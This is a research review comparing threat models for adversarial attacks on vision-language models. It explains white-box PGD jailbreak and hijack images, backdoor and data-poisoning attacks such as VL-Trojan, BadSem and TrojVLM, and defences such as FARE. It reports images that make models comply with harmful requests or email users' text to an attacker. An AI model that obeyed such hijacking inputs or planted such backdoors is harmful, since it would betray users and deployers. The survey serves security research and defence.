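# Adversarial attacks on large vision-language models: white-box, backdoor, query-based and transfer-based threat models compared

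## Vision-language models, adversarial images and what a threat model specifies

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Researchers often call them multimodal large language models, or MLLMs.

An attacker who controls the image given to a vision-language model can sometimes control the model's answer. Typically, the attacker alters a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The model then describes something that is not in the photograph, or complies with a request it would normally refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the method to 2013, when two research groups independently worked out how to compute such patterns for simpler machine-learning systems.

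Published attacks differ most in the access they require. Some need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and others require the attacker to influence its training. Still others use the model's replies or are developed on a different model. These differences matter because many of the most capable VLMs are closed-source, meaning the owner keeps the weights private and sells answers through an interface.

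### From pixels to text

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, one of the simplest VLMs, which has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. LLaVA uses CLIP, an open encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. A projector then multiplies each vector by a matrix W to give it the same length as the vectors that represent words: H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is the result passed to the language model. The language model processes the image vectors and the user's words as one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives much the same account of a later open model, Qwen2.5-VL. Its language model's context includes the patch vectors in the same way as the vectors for any other token (a word or piece of a word).

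The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one and appends it to the answer. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the selected tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the image, the question and the tokens already written. If "a red bus" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.36. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives a tiny number, so researchers usually add their logarithms instead, which here gives a log probability of about −1.02.

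Most disputes about attacking closed models stem from the difference between these probabilities and the visible text. A slight change to a few pixels might lower the probability of "bus" from 0.80 to 0.79 without changing the written answer. An attacker can tell that this change helped only by reading the probabilities, because the text shows no progress until a word changes.

Newer models keep the three parts. *Hawkeye* (2026) calls encoder, projector and language model the "standard recipe", and Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) follows it with some refinements. Its projector merges each two-by-two block of image features into a single token, and features from three depths of the encoder also feed into the first three layers of the language model. Liu and colleagues never altered CLIP's weights, so an attacker who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of LLaVA's image encoder. Qwen, however, started from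 a public encoder, SigLIP-2, and continued training it with the rest of the model, so the public version is similar but not identical to the encoder in Qwen3-VL.

Some models have no separate encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs across a range of sizes. They report that most modern models still use a pretrained encoder, and that the encoder-free design did worse on images at every scale they trained. But the gap shrank with scale, and they extrapolate that it would close at around 10²² computing operations, roughly a thousandth of their estimate for Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model. Outsiders generally cannot check which design a closed-source model uses. If it has no separate encoder, attacks that rely on a familiar encoder would presumably be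 less effective.

### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is an ordinary image x plus a perturbation δ chosen to make the model err. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 16/255, each value may change by at most 16, or 6.3 per cent of the scale. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136, and a value of 250 may rise only to 255, where the scale ends. The attacker may change every value at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

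This measure, the L∞ norm, permits small changes to every value. The L₀ norm limits how many values change but lets each of them change a great deal, which suits an attack that places a conspicuous patch on part of the picture. Neither norm measures what people notice, yet papers usually call a perturbation imperceptible on the basis of ε alone.

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, tested several budgets for jailbreak images, which are optimised to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. For one category of harmful prompt, the open model InstructBLIP complied 5 per cent of the time with an ordinary image. The rate rose to 55 per cent at 16/255, 65 at 32/255, 75 at 64/255 and 80 with no limit, so the smallest budget produced most of the increase. In another category, the rate reached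 80 per cent at 32/255 but fell to 60 at 64/255. The drop is probably noise, since the test had only 40 prompts across four categories.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong output. Let F be the model and L a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from some reference text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the two aims as optimisation problems:

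- untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(F(x + δ), true answer)
- targeted: choose δ to minimise L(F(x + δ), attacker's chosen answer)

In both cases δ must stay within the budget. The targeted problem is normally much harder, because a photograph of a bus has many wrong descriptions and the attacker wants a particular one. For jailbreak images, Jain and colleagues replace the chosen answer with a class of answers, so the attacker maximises the probability that the output contains forbidden content.

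A universal attack reuses one perturbation. Against image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, this is a single pattern that causes errors when the attacker adds it to most images. With VLMs, the attacker can also reuse one image with many questions. Guan and colleagues tested this by optimising an image on 66 harmful instructions and trying it with 100 others. With no limit on the perturbation, the image succeeded on 83 per cent of the new instructions against InstructBLIP, 73 per cent against LLaVA and 60 per cent against MiniGPT-4, another open model.

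To find a good perturbation, an attacker wants the gradient. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer "a dog", and the loss is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The gradient lists, for every pixel value in the image, the rate at which the loss would change if that value alone increased slightly. The attacker nudges each value in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats. An attacker who has the weights can compute all 150,528 entries in a single backward pass. Without the weights, the attacker must estimate the gradient from the model's behaviour, or take it from another model and hope that it is close enough.

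### The questions a threat model answers

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows, can observe and can change. NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's resources are a fifth factor.

When does the attacker act? It may be during training, while the model's weights are still changing, or during use, when they are fixed.

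A threat model specifies what the attacker can read, which may be the model's weights, its output probabilities, only the text of its answer, or nothing at all. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that papers often compared attacks that relied on different assumptions about what the attacker can read. When they reran some comparisons on equal terms, a new method's claimed advantage over an old one could disappear.

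A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, which is usually the input image. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the training so that the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later input, to show it.

What is the goal? It may be a wrong description, one particular wrong description, or a harmful answer.

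A threat model also specifies the attacker's limits, including how much the pixels may change and how many queries the attacker may send. Suya and colleagues list three things that limit queries to a commercial service: caps on how many requests a customer may send, the price of each request, and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. Guan and colleagues allowed themselves 50,000 runs of the model, which took between 10 and 30 hours per model on one graphics processor. That is cheap on one's own hardware, but a company that bills and logs every request would charge for all 50,000 near-identical images and could notice the pattern.

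The four threat models make the following assumptions.

| Threat model | When the attacker acts | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | During use | The target's weights, and so its gradients and probabilities | The image | Pixels |
| Backdoor | During training, then during use to show the trigger | Some training data, not necessarily the finished weights | Training data or process, then the image | Number of altered examples |
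| Query-based | During use, over many requests | The target's replies: probabilities (score-based) or the final answer only (decision-based) | The image | Queries, money, pixels |
| Transfer-based | During use, with a finished image | Everything in a surrogate model, nothing from the target | The image | Pixels, choice of surrogate |

### What "black-box" leaves open

Most papers use a coarser vocabulary, in which white-box means full access, black-box means none, and grey-box means anything in between. But black-box covers at least three kinds of access, and the differences between them determine whether an attack works on a commercial model.

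An attacker who gets no feedback builds the image elsewhere and submits it once. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) defines transfer attacks in this strict way, with no interaction with the target while the attacker prepares the image. With answer-only feedback, the attacker can query the target and adjust the image, but sees only the final output. With probability feedback, the attacker also sees how close each attempt came. Suya and colleagues divide probability feedback into interfaces that return scores for every possible label and interfaces that return only the top few. They thought the top-few setting was the most likely for deployed classifiers, but found only one attack designed for it.

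Authors also define these categories differently, so the same attack can be classified differently depending on the source. NIST classifies attacks that use a model's probabilities as black-box. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits black-box to queries alone and counts access to logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, as grey-box. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) defines grey-box as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

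Guan and colleagues describe their attack as black-box because it needs no gradients, which is fair by NIST's definition. But the loss it minimises is the negative log probability of harmful sentences that the attacker has chosen in advance, and an interface that returns only text does not return that probability. They ran the attack on three open models, where the probability is available. Their results are good evidence that an attacker can do without gradients, but rather weak evidence about services that return only text.

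Jain and colleagues treat the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge, which are often confused, as separate axes. Their survey groups attacks into four families by goal: attacks on the correctness of answers, attacks on safety rules, attacks that hijack the model's instructions, and attacks on training. An attacker in any family can have any level of knowledge. For example, someone who wants a jailbreak may or may not have the model's weights, and a white-box attacker may only want to cause a wrong caption. This scheme is a better starting point than a single list of attacks, but its families overlap somewhat. "Attacks on training" describes when an attacker acts more than what the attacker wants, so the survey has to list one backdoor that produces jailbreaks in two families.

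Jain and colleagues tabulate details for 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. The black-box count doesn't show that most published attacks already threaten closed models, because it combines query-based and transfer-based attacks with simpler methods such as writing the harmful request inside the picture. The labels also fit loosely. The table lists Shadowcast, a poisoning attack that slips doctored image–caption pairs into training data, in the white-box, grey-box and black-box rows.

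### The argument that closed models are largely out of reach

A fairly natural argument runs from these definitions to a reassuring conclusion:

1. White-box attacks need the target's weights, which the owner of a closed-source model withholds.
2. Backdoor attacks need access to the training, which the owner controls.
3. Query-based attacks need output probabilities, which the owner need not return.
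4. Transfer-based attacks need a surrogate that closely resembles the target, and outsiders have no assurance of finding one.

Closed-source models are therefore largely out of reach of adversarial images.

The premise about weights is true by definition, although Li and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only part of a multimodal system, such as its vision encoder, and the owner may have taken that part from a public source. The premise about training is less secure because it depends on how much the owner controls. Companies collect training data from the open web, and an attacker has training-data control in NIST's sense if they can insert or modify only some of the examples.

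The premise about probabilities has to be a claim that, without them, attacking a model that answers in free text takes too many queries to be practical. It cannot be true by definition, because decision-based attacks use no probabilities. The practical claim may well be right, but it needs evidence about VLMs, since most work on decision-based attacks concerns classifiers, which output a single label.

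The premise about surrogates holds to varying degrees. Suya and colleagues agree that success depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that targeted transfer attacks still have limited effect on advanced closed-source models, partly because they rely on features specific to the surrogate. However, Guan and colleagues, who also say that white-box images transfer poorly, found that images from their own method, built on MiniGPT-4, succeeded against other open models up to 64 per cent of the time. Two of their three models share a language model, so the surrogate may have been fairly similar to its targets.

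Attackers can also combine threat models from different rows of the table, contrary to the argument's assumption. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks on classifiers that use a surrogate to find a promising starting image, then refine it with a modest number of queries to the target. These attacks can work with a poorer surrogate than a pure transfer attack requires and fewer queries than a pure query attack.

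## White-box attacks: using the model's own gradients

A white-box attacker has a complete working copy of the target model. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, require only that the attacker can compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to the image. To do this, the attacker needs the weights, the architecture and the preprocessing, which resizes the picture and rescales its pixel values before they reach the encoder. The whole pipeline must also be differentiable. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, built such a pipeline for several open models, from the pixels to the scores the language model uses to pick its next token. The attacker can then calculate how each pixel value affects any number the model computes along the way.

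Preprocessing is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) describe an attacker who has a model's architecture, weights and gradients but does not know how the operator preprocesses images. They call this setting black-box, but it is closer to white-box access to a model inside a partly known system, and the unknown preprocessing matters a good deal.

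### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a targeted attack it works as follows:

1. Choose a loss that is low when the model does what the attacker wants.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small step α, up where the gradient is negative and down where it is positive.
4. Clip the result: pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the 0–255 scale.
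5. Repeat from step 2.

One round is x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇L(x))). An untargeted attack replaces the minus with a plus to raise the loss on the true answer.

Take an invented image with three pixel values, 120, 200 and 60, and a budget of 4. Suppose the model gives the attacker's chosen answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z starts at −2. Raising the first value by one adds 0.2 to z, raising the second subtracts 0.3, and raising the third adds 0.05. The loss is the negative log of the probability. Its gradient at the start is (−0.18, +0.26, −0.04), so the attacker raises the first and third values and lowers the second. With a step of 3, the attack runs like this:

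| Stage | Pixel values | Probability of chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120, 200, 60 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| After one step | 123, 197, 63 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| After two steps, before clipping | 126, 194, 66 | not used | not used |
| After two steps, clipped to the budget | 124, 196, 64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

No value moved by more than 4, yet the chosen answer went from unlikely to more likely than not.

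PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves a pixel value that barely affects the loss as far as one that affects it strongly. This makes sense under an L∞ budget, which limits each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by moving an unimportant value less. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best perturbation would move every value by the full ε in its favourable direction, and the loss would change by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 of these entries. Even if each unit of change in a value shifted the loss by only 0.00001, moving every value by 16 would shift it by about 24. Real models are not linear, so the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

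An older method, FGSM, takes a single step, while PGD runs vary from 20 steps to 10,000. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that an attack seeking one exact output succeeded far less often with 500 steps than with 10,000, so a model that survives a short attack may still fail against a longer one.

### Three losses and the parts of the model they need

The loss determines what the attack achieves and how much of the model the attacker must have. Three kinds cover most of the literature.

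| Loss | What the attacker computes | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text loss | Minimise −log P(chosen text), given the altered image and the question | Encoder, projector and language model |
| Feature loss | Bring the image's vectors close to those of another image, or drive them away from the original's | Encoder, and sometimes the projector |
| Untargeted loss | Maximise −log P(correct answer), given the altered image and the question | Encoder, projector and language model, plus a correct answer |

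The text loss gives the most precise control. The attacker feeds the chosen text into the model as though the model had already written it and reads off the probability of each token, so one pass scores the whole text. For jailbreaks, the chosen text can be just the opening of a response, because Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful output tends to keep producing it without further steering.

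The feature loss is computed from the image encoder's output, without using the language model. An attacker might alter a photograph of a bus so that its encoder vectors nearly match those of a photograph of a dog, and the language model would then receive almost the same input as it would for the dog. The attacker can therefore change only what the image appears to show. Bailey and colleagues tried to match an image's vectors to those of a written instruction, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour.

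Dropping the language model can make an attack better, though. An image optimised against one question may leave the answers to other questions intact. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on InstructBLIP, whose projector takes the question as input along with the image. The test used 32 photographs with 50 questions each, and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. InstructBLIP scored 78.0 on the clean images. An untargeted loss through the whole model cut this to 42.4 when the attacker knew the 50 questions, but only to 54.5 when the attacker used 25 unrelated ones. With a feature loss at the projector's output, the unrelated questions brought the score down to 44.1, nearly as low as when the attacker knew what users would ask.

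The untargeted loss is even simpler when CLIP is used alone as a classifier. The attacker compares the image's vector with the vector for each class name and changes the image to shift similarity away from the correct class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use this loss in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. It requires CLIP's image and text encoders but no language model.

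### The demonstrations of 2023

Three papers from 2023 established that these methods work on VLMs, and that they can break safety training as well as cause errors.

Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and used PGD to maximise the probability that the model would open with a chosen toxic phrase, running at most 500 steps with no real limit on the perturbation. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. The perturbations needed were still small, and smallest for LLaVA. The test for success was loose, since the chosen words only had to appear somewhere in the output, but a 100 per cent success rate leaves little doubt that the attack works. The best text-only attacks they tried, which were allowed 30 tokens, made the aligned language model Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8 per cent of cases.

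In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) looked for one image that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and ran 5,000 steps of PGD on a picture of a panda to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce them. Then they paired the image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, compliance with requests for attacks on identity groups rose from 26.2 to 61.5 per cent. More surprisingly, compliance with requests about violence and crime rose from 50.1 to 80.0 per cent, although the 66 sentences did not cover those topics. The attack seems to have shifted the model's general behaviour rather than taught it particular sentences.

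MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack, as it complied with half of the violent requests even when shown an ordinary picture of a panda. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated a larger automated test on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had much stronger safety training. The attack raised that model's share of toxic outputs from 9.2 to 52.3 per cent.

Qi and colleagues also ran a text attack with the same loss, which took about 12 times as much computation and did worse than even the image attack with perturbations limited to 16/255. Images give the attacker a much larger search space. A 224-by-224 image, which takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, has around 10^362,507 possible values, compared with roughly 10^128 for 32 tokens of text. Pixels also change almost continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient, whereas words have to be swapped whole. Qi and colleagues noted that better text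 attacks might narrow the gap.

Bailey and colleagues tested how much control an image can give an attacker over LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model. They optimised the jailbreak images over a set of harmful requests and the others over 52,000 ordinary instructions, so that each image would work with many inputs. In their strictest test, the model had to answer 1,000 instructions not used to build the image with the same exact sentence, which directed the user to a download. Other images made the model comply with harmful requests, or copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker.

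| Budget | Exact sentence | Leaked user text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |

Bailey's attack never succeeded at 2/255 but was highly reliable at 4/255. Even so, 2/255 is not a safe level. Schlarmann and colleagues later attacked a newer LLaVA at 2/255 with six target texts on 25 images each, and the model produced the attacker's text in all 150 cases. Their task was easier in one respect, since each image had to work with only one prompt, and they used 10,000 steps of a stronger PGD variant. Bailey's attack probably failed at 2/255 because its task was harder and its search was weaker, not because the model was robust at that level.

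Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, which was evidently much harder than forcing a fixed sentence. Most answers would be the same whether or not the tower had moved, so a loss on the answer text would provide little signal. They instead trained the image to reproduce all the output probabilities that the model gives when a text prompt tells it to treat the claim as true. The image worked on 85 per cent of 20 test questions with no limit on the perturbation, but on only 10 per cent with a limit of 16/255.

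### Models hardened by adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and corrects its response to the attacked images. The developer chooses the weights θ that minimise the average, over training images x, of the maximum loss L(θ; x + δ) across all perturbations δ within the budget. PGD approximates this maximum.

Qi and colleagues thought this too expensive for models of this size. Schlarmann and colleagues avoided most of the cost by retraining only the vision encoder, which took about 0.2 per cent of the computation that went into CLIP. Their method, FARE, is built on a feature loss:

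L = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_original(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ_original is the original CLIP encoder. φ learns to produce nearly the same vectors for an attacked image as φ_original produces for the clean one. A developer can therefore use φ in an existing LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model.

Attacks seeking one exact text at a perturbation budget of 4/255 succeeded against LLaVA 100 per cent of the time with plain CLIP, but never with a FARE encoder trained at that budget. Untargeted attacks still made its captions much worse. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches those written by people. On the COCO photograph collection, the attacks lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 3.1 with plain CLIP and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE.

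FARE also helped against jailbreak images, which need not be subtle because the attacker submits them. Schlarmann and colleagues reran Qi's attack at 64/255, far above the budget used in training. LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 harmful requests with plain CLIP and 23 with FARE. Without an attack, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively. They warned that the test might overestimate robustness because people were still improving the attacks.

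Malik and colleagues showed in June 2026 that a stronger test lowers the figures. They doubled the budget to 8/255, and LLaVA with FARE scored 48.6 on COCO when the attacker worked from one reference caption. The score dropped to 17.9 when the attacker used several captions and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Targeted attacks, which had failed completely against FARE at 4/255 in the earlier work, now largely succeeded.

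Malik and colleagues start with encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained from the start on web-scale image-caption data. They argue that FARE's robustness is limited because it has to stay close to CLIP's original vectors. They dropped this constraint and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to fit the new encoder. The table gives averages over two captioning tests (CIDEr) and four question-answering tests (accuracy), with the stronger attack at 8/255.

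| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder adversarially trained at web scale | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Same encoder, with adversarial training of the other parts too | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The best version still loses more than half its captioning score under attack, but it does far better than plain CLIP, whose score collapses. The order of training also matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its score under attack fell to zero. The language model apparently cannot learn to correct for the encoder's vectors when an attacker can move them almost anywhere.

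These experiments are recent, but they used a model from 2023, and there is less evidence on newer open-weight models. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two PGD-type attacks did not significantly weaken a new safety defence on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. This is encouraging, but failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence is secure. Bailey and colleagues point out that many earlier defences looked secure because they obscured the gradient, then failed against attacks designed to get around this.

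This problem is especially acute for defences that add randomness. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA processed it, and performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the hardened models. The noise partly undid the attack, raising the similarity between the vectors of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means identical direction. The defence held up even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies, but not against an attacker with full knowledge who adapted to it. *PDA* (2026), which describes a random paraphrasing defence, likewise notes that ordinary PGD may be the wrong test, because the attacker differentiates through only one random version of the input.

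### What white-box success says about closed models

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful image exists within the budget and that someone with the weights can find it, but not that someone without the weights can. Within 16/255 of a single photograph, each of 150,528 values has up to 33 possible settings, and almost all of the resulting images are harmless. An attacker uses the gradient to find the rare images that work. Malik's noise defence depends on most nearby images being harmless, since random noise left LLaVA's performance on clean images largely intact.

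Outsiders cannot run the test on a closed-source model, so they can only infer that such images exist for it. Bailey and colleagues cautiously suggest that weaknesses in open models may also exist in similar form in closed ones, though exposing them would take other methods. The inference seems sound for models that nobody has hardened, since every unhardened VLM in the experiments above broke under a strong attack. But those VLMs were hardly independent cases, because all of them used CLIP or a close relative as the encoder. A company could also have hardened its own model without saying so.

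There is some reason to doubt that many companies have adopted robust image encoders such as FARE. In Malik's tests, FARE cut LLaVA's accuracy at reading text in images from 42.9 to 31.0 per cent, and the best robust encoder of the same size still lowered it by about four points. Reading documents and screenshots is much of what customers pay for, so a company would have to accept visibly worse performance on ordinary work to prevent an attack that its customers may never face.

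White-box results bear directly on deployed systems in three situations, although someone defending a closed model could accept all this and still argue that a weakness nobody can find does no harm. Bailey's images give this argument some support, because they failed completely on a model that wasn't used to build them.

A model's weights can leak, and an attacker with a stolen copy can use it to build adversarial images and submit them to the paid service. The images should work for as long as the owner serves the same weights with the same preprocessing. Withholding the weights therefore protects a model only until they leak, whereas a hardened encoder would still help afterward.

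Many products also run on open-weight models, as Bailey and colleagues point out. A product may look closed to its users, but anyone who works out which model it uses can download that model and attack it with gradients. The operator may have fine-tuned the weights or may compress uploaded images, and either could make the perturbation fail. Bailey and colleagues tested two defences, JPEG compression and added noise. Images with larger perturbation budgets withstood noise better, and images in which the attacker controlled a large patch that could appear anywhere in the picture survived high levels of both.

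The owner of a closed model has white-box access to it, and can use adversarial images to measure its worst-case behaviour before release. Carlini and colleagues say they used adversarial images for this purpose, and were mostly not modelling any particular attacker. The owner's result would also be informative about every weaker attacker, because an outsider who alters an image within the same budget chooses from the same set of images with less information.

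A model's owner learns much more from a successful attack than from a failed one. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with text attacks. They first used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2, an older language model, produce a particular rare word, so they knew a solution existed. A leading attack then failed to find one in almost 90 per cent of cases. Similarly, if the owner of a closed VLM ran PGD for a few hundred steps and found nothing, a successful attack might still exist.

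## Backdoor attacks: altering the training instead of the input

A backdoor attacker adds a weakness to a model during training, whereas a white-box attacker looks for weaknesses that training happened to leave. Anyone who knows the backdoor's trigger can then set off the planted behaviour, usually without computing gradients. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a picture or an odd word in the user's question.

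### The two conditions and the training objective

A backdoored model behaves like a normally trained model unless its input contains the trigger, in which case it does what the attacker chose. The normal behavior keeps the backdoor hidden, since a developer's ordinary tests won't contain the trigger and the model will pass them.

Each condition corresponds to one term in the training objective. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares 12 attacks on VLMs, gives the objective in roughly this form:

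loss = Σ ℓ(F(x, q), y) over clean examples + λ · Σ ℓ(F(x′, q′), y′) over poisoned examples

F is the model, x an image, q a question and y the correct answer. In a poisoned example, the image x′ or the question q′ contains the trigger, and y′ is the attacker's chosen answer. The function ℓ is low when the model gives the example's answer a high probability, so minimizing the sum trains the model to meet both conditions.

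The weight λ depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who only contributes examples must accept λ = 1, because training treats all examples alike. They can strengthen the second term only by contributing more examples. An attacker who runs the training can raise λ or replace either loss.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. BackdoorVLM uses 20,000 clean examples, so a rate of 1 per cent means about 200 poisoned ones. Training processes 128 examples at a time, so an average batch contains one or two poisoned examples. An attacker can't tell from the rate alone whether the same 200 would be enough in a dataset ten times larger, where they would make up only 0.1 per cent.

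### Adding examples to the training data

Papers use the term "backdoor attack" for attackers with three quite different levels of access. The weakest attacker can only add examples to the training data and cannot control how the developer trains the model.

In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the instruction tuning of OpenFlamingo, an open VLM. Instruction tuning is a late stage of training in which the model learns to follow requests by training on sample images, instructions and answers. The vision encoder's weights stay fixed during this stage, which makes an ordinary patch a poor trigger. The encoder produces almost the same vectors with or without the patch, so the rest of the model has to learn to give two different answers to nearly the same input.

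Liang and colleagues solved this by optimising the patch. They used the encoder's gradients to find a pattern that moves an image's vectors away from those of the clean image and towards those of other patched images. The rest of the model can then easily learn to distinguish patched images from clean ones. With about 58 poisoned examples (0.25 per cent), the optimised patch made the model name the attacker's object in 96.7 per cent of captions, compared with 0.7 per cent for an ordinary patch. With 116 examples and an added text trigger, the rate was 99.8 per cent, and the model's captions for clean images were as good as before.

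The attacker in these tests knew which encoder the model used. When Liang and colleagues optimised the patch on three other versions of CLIP instead, the success rate with the patch alone dropped to 1.1, 0.7 and 64.6 per cent. Adding a short text trigger to the question brought it back above 97 per cent in all three cases. An attacker therefore needs a good surrogate for the encoder, much as a transfer-based attacker does, unless they can also add a few characters to the question.

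A backdoor trigger can also depend on the meaning of the picture. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSem, an attack triggered by a mismatch between image and question, such as a question about a red curtain when the curtain is white. The attacker knows nothing about the model or how the developer will train it. BadSem succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on average across four VLMs, and remained effective at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. Neither further fine-tuning nor a system prompt telling the model to watch for mismatches removed the backdoor.

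Innocent users will set off BadSem's trigger by accident. Zhong and colleagues give the example of children who call every tablet an iPad, and count such accidents among the ways the attack could do harm. But they are also a drawback for the attacker, because a backdoor that fires whenever someone misnames an object is much easier to discover, and it satisfies the first condition only if users describe their pictures correctly.

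*Shadowcast* (2024) stretches the definition of a backdoor further because it needs no special trigger. It aims to mislead ordinary users with ordinary prompts. Each poisoned image looks to a person like a good match for its text, but small pixel changes make the encoder represent it as a different concept. The model learns to associate the text with that other concept, and later misdescribes genuine pictures of it. BackdoorVLM includes Shadowcast among backdoor attacks, but if the "trigger" is any picture of a certain person or product, the model misbehaves on normal inputs, and it seems clearer to call the attack poisoning without a backdoor.

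### Controlling the training, or publishing a poisoned part

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who has all the training data and controls the whole training process. The attacker uses a pattern of 20 by 20 pixels as a trigger to make the model insert a chosen word, sentence or web address into an otherwise accurate caption. The attack trains only the adaptor that connects the encoder to the language model, which limits the computation needed.

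Control over the loss was important here, and an attacker who only contributes data wouldn't have it. With the standard loss alone, the model sometimes ignored the picture, repeated the inserted text or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon". Lyu and colleagues added a second loss that compares vectors instead of exact words. At each position, it rewards the model when the vector of its predicted token points in nearly the same direction as that of the correct token. This keeps the rest of the caption close to the meaning of the image.

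*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) presents VLOOD, which also requires control over the loss but needs only about 3,000 image–text pairs, drawn from a different source than the model's own data. One loss preserves the model's behaviour on clean images, another keeps its answers coherent when the trigger appears, and the balance between clean and poisoned examples shifts automatically during training. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes both TrojVLM and VLOOD as possible without the original training data, which appears to conflict with TrojVLM's stated assumption of access to all of it. The difference matters little for a closed model, because both attacks require the attacker to run the training.

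An attacker can also publish a poisoned model or component and wait for others to adopt it. The attacker must fully control one component's training but needs no control over the victim's. BackdoorVLM puts this attack in the same category as TrojVLM, which obscures the difference, since an outsider can upload an encoder but can't run a company's training.

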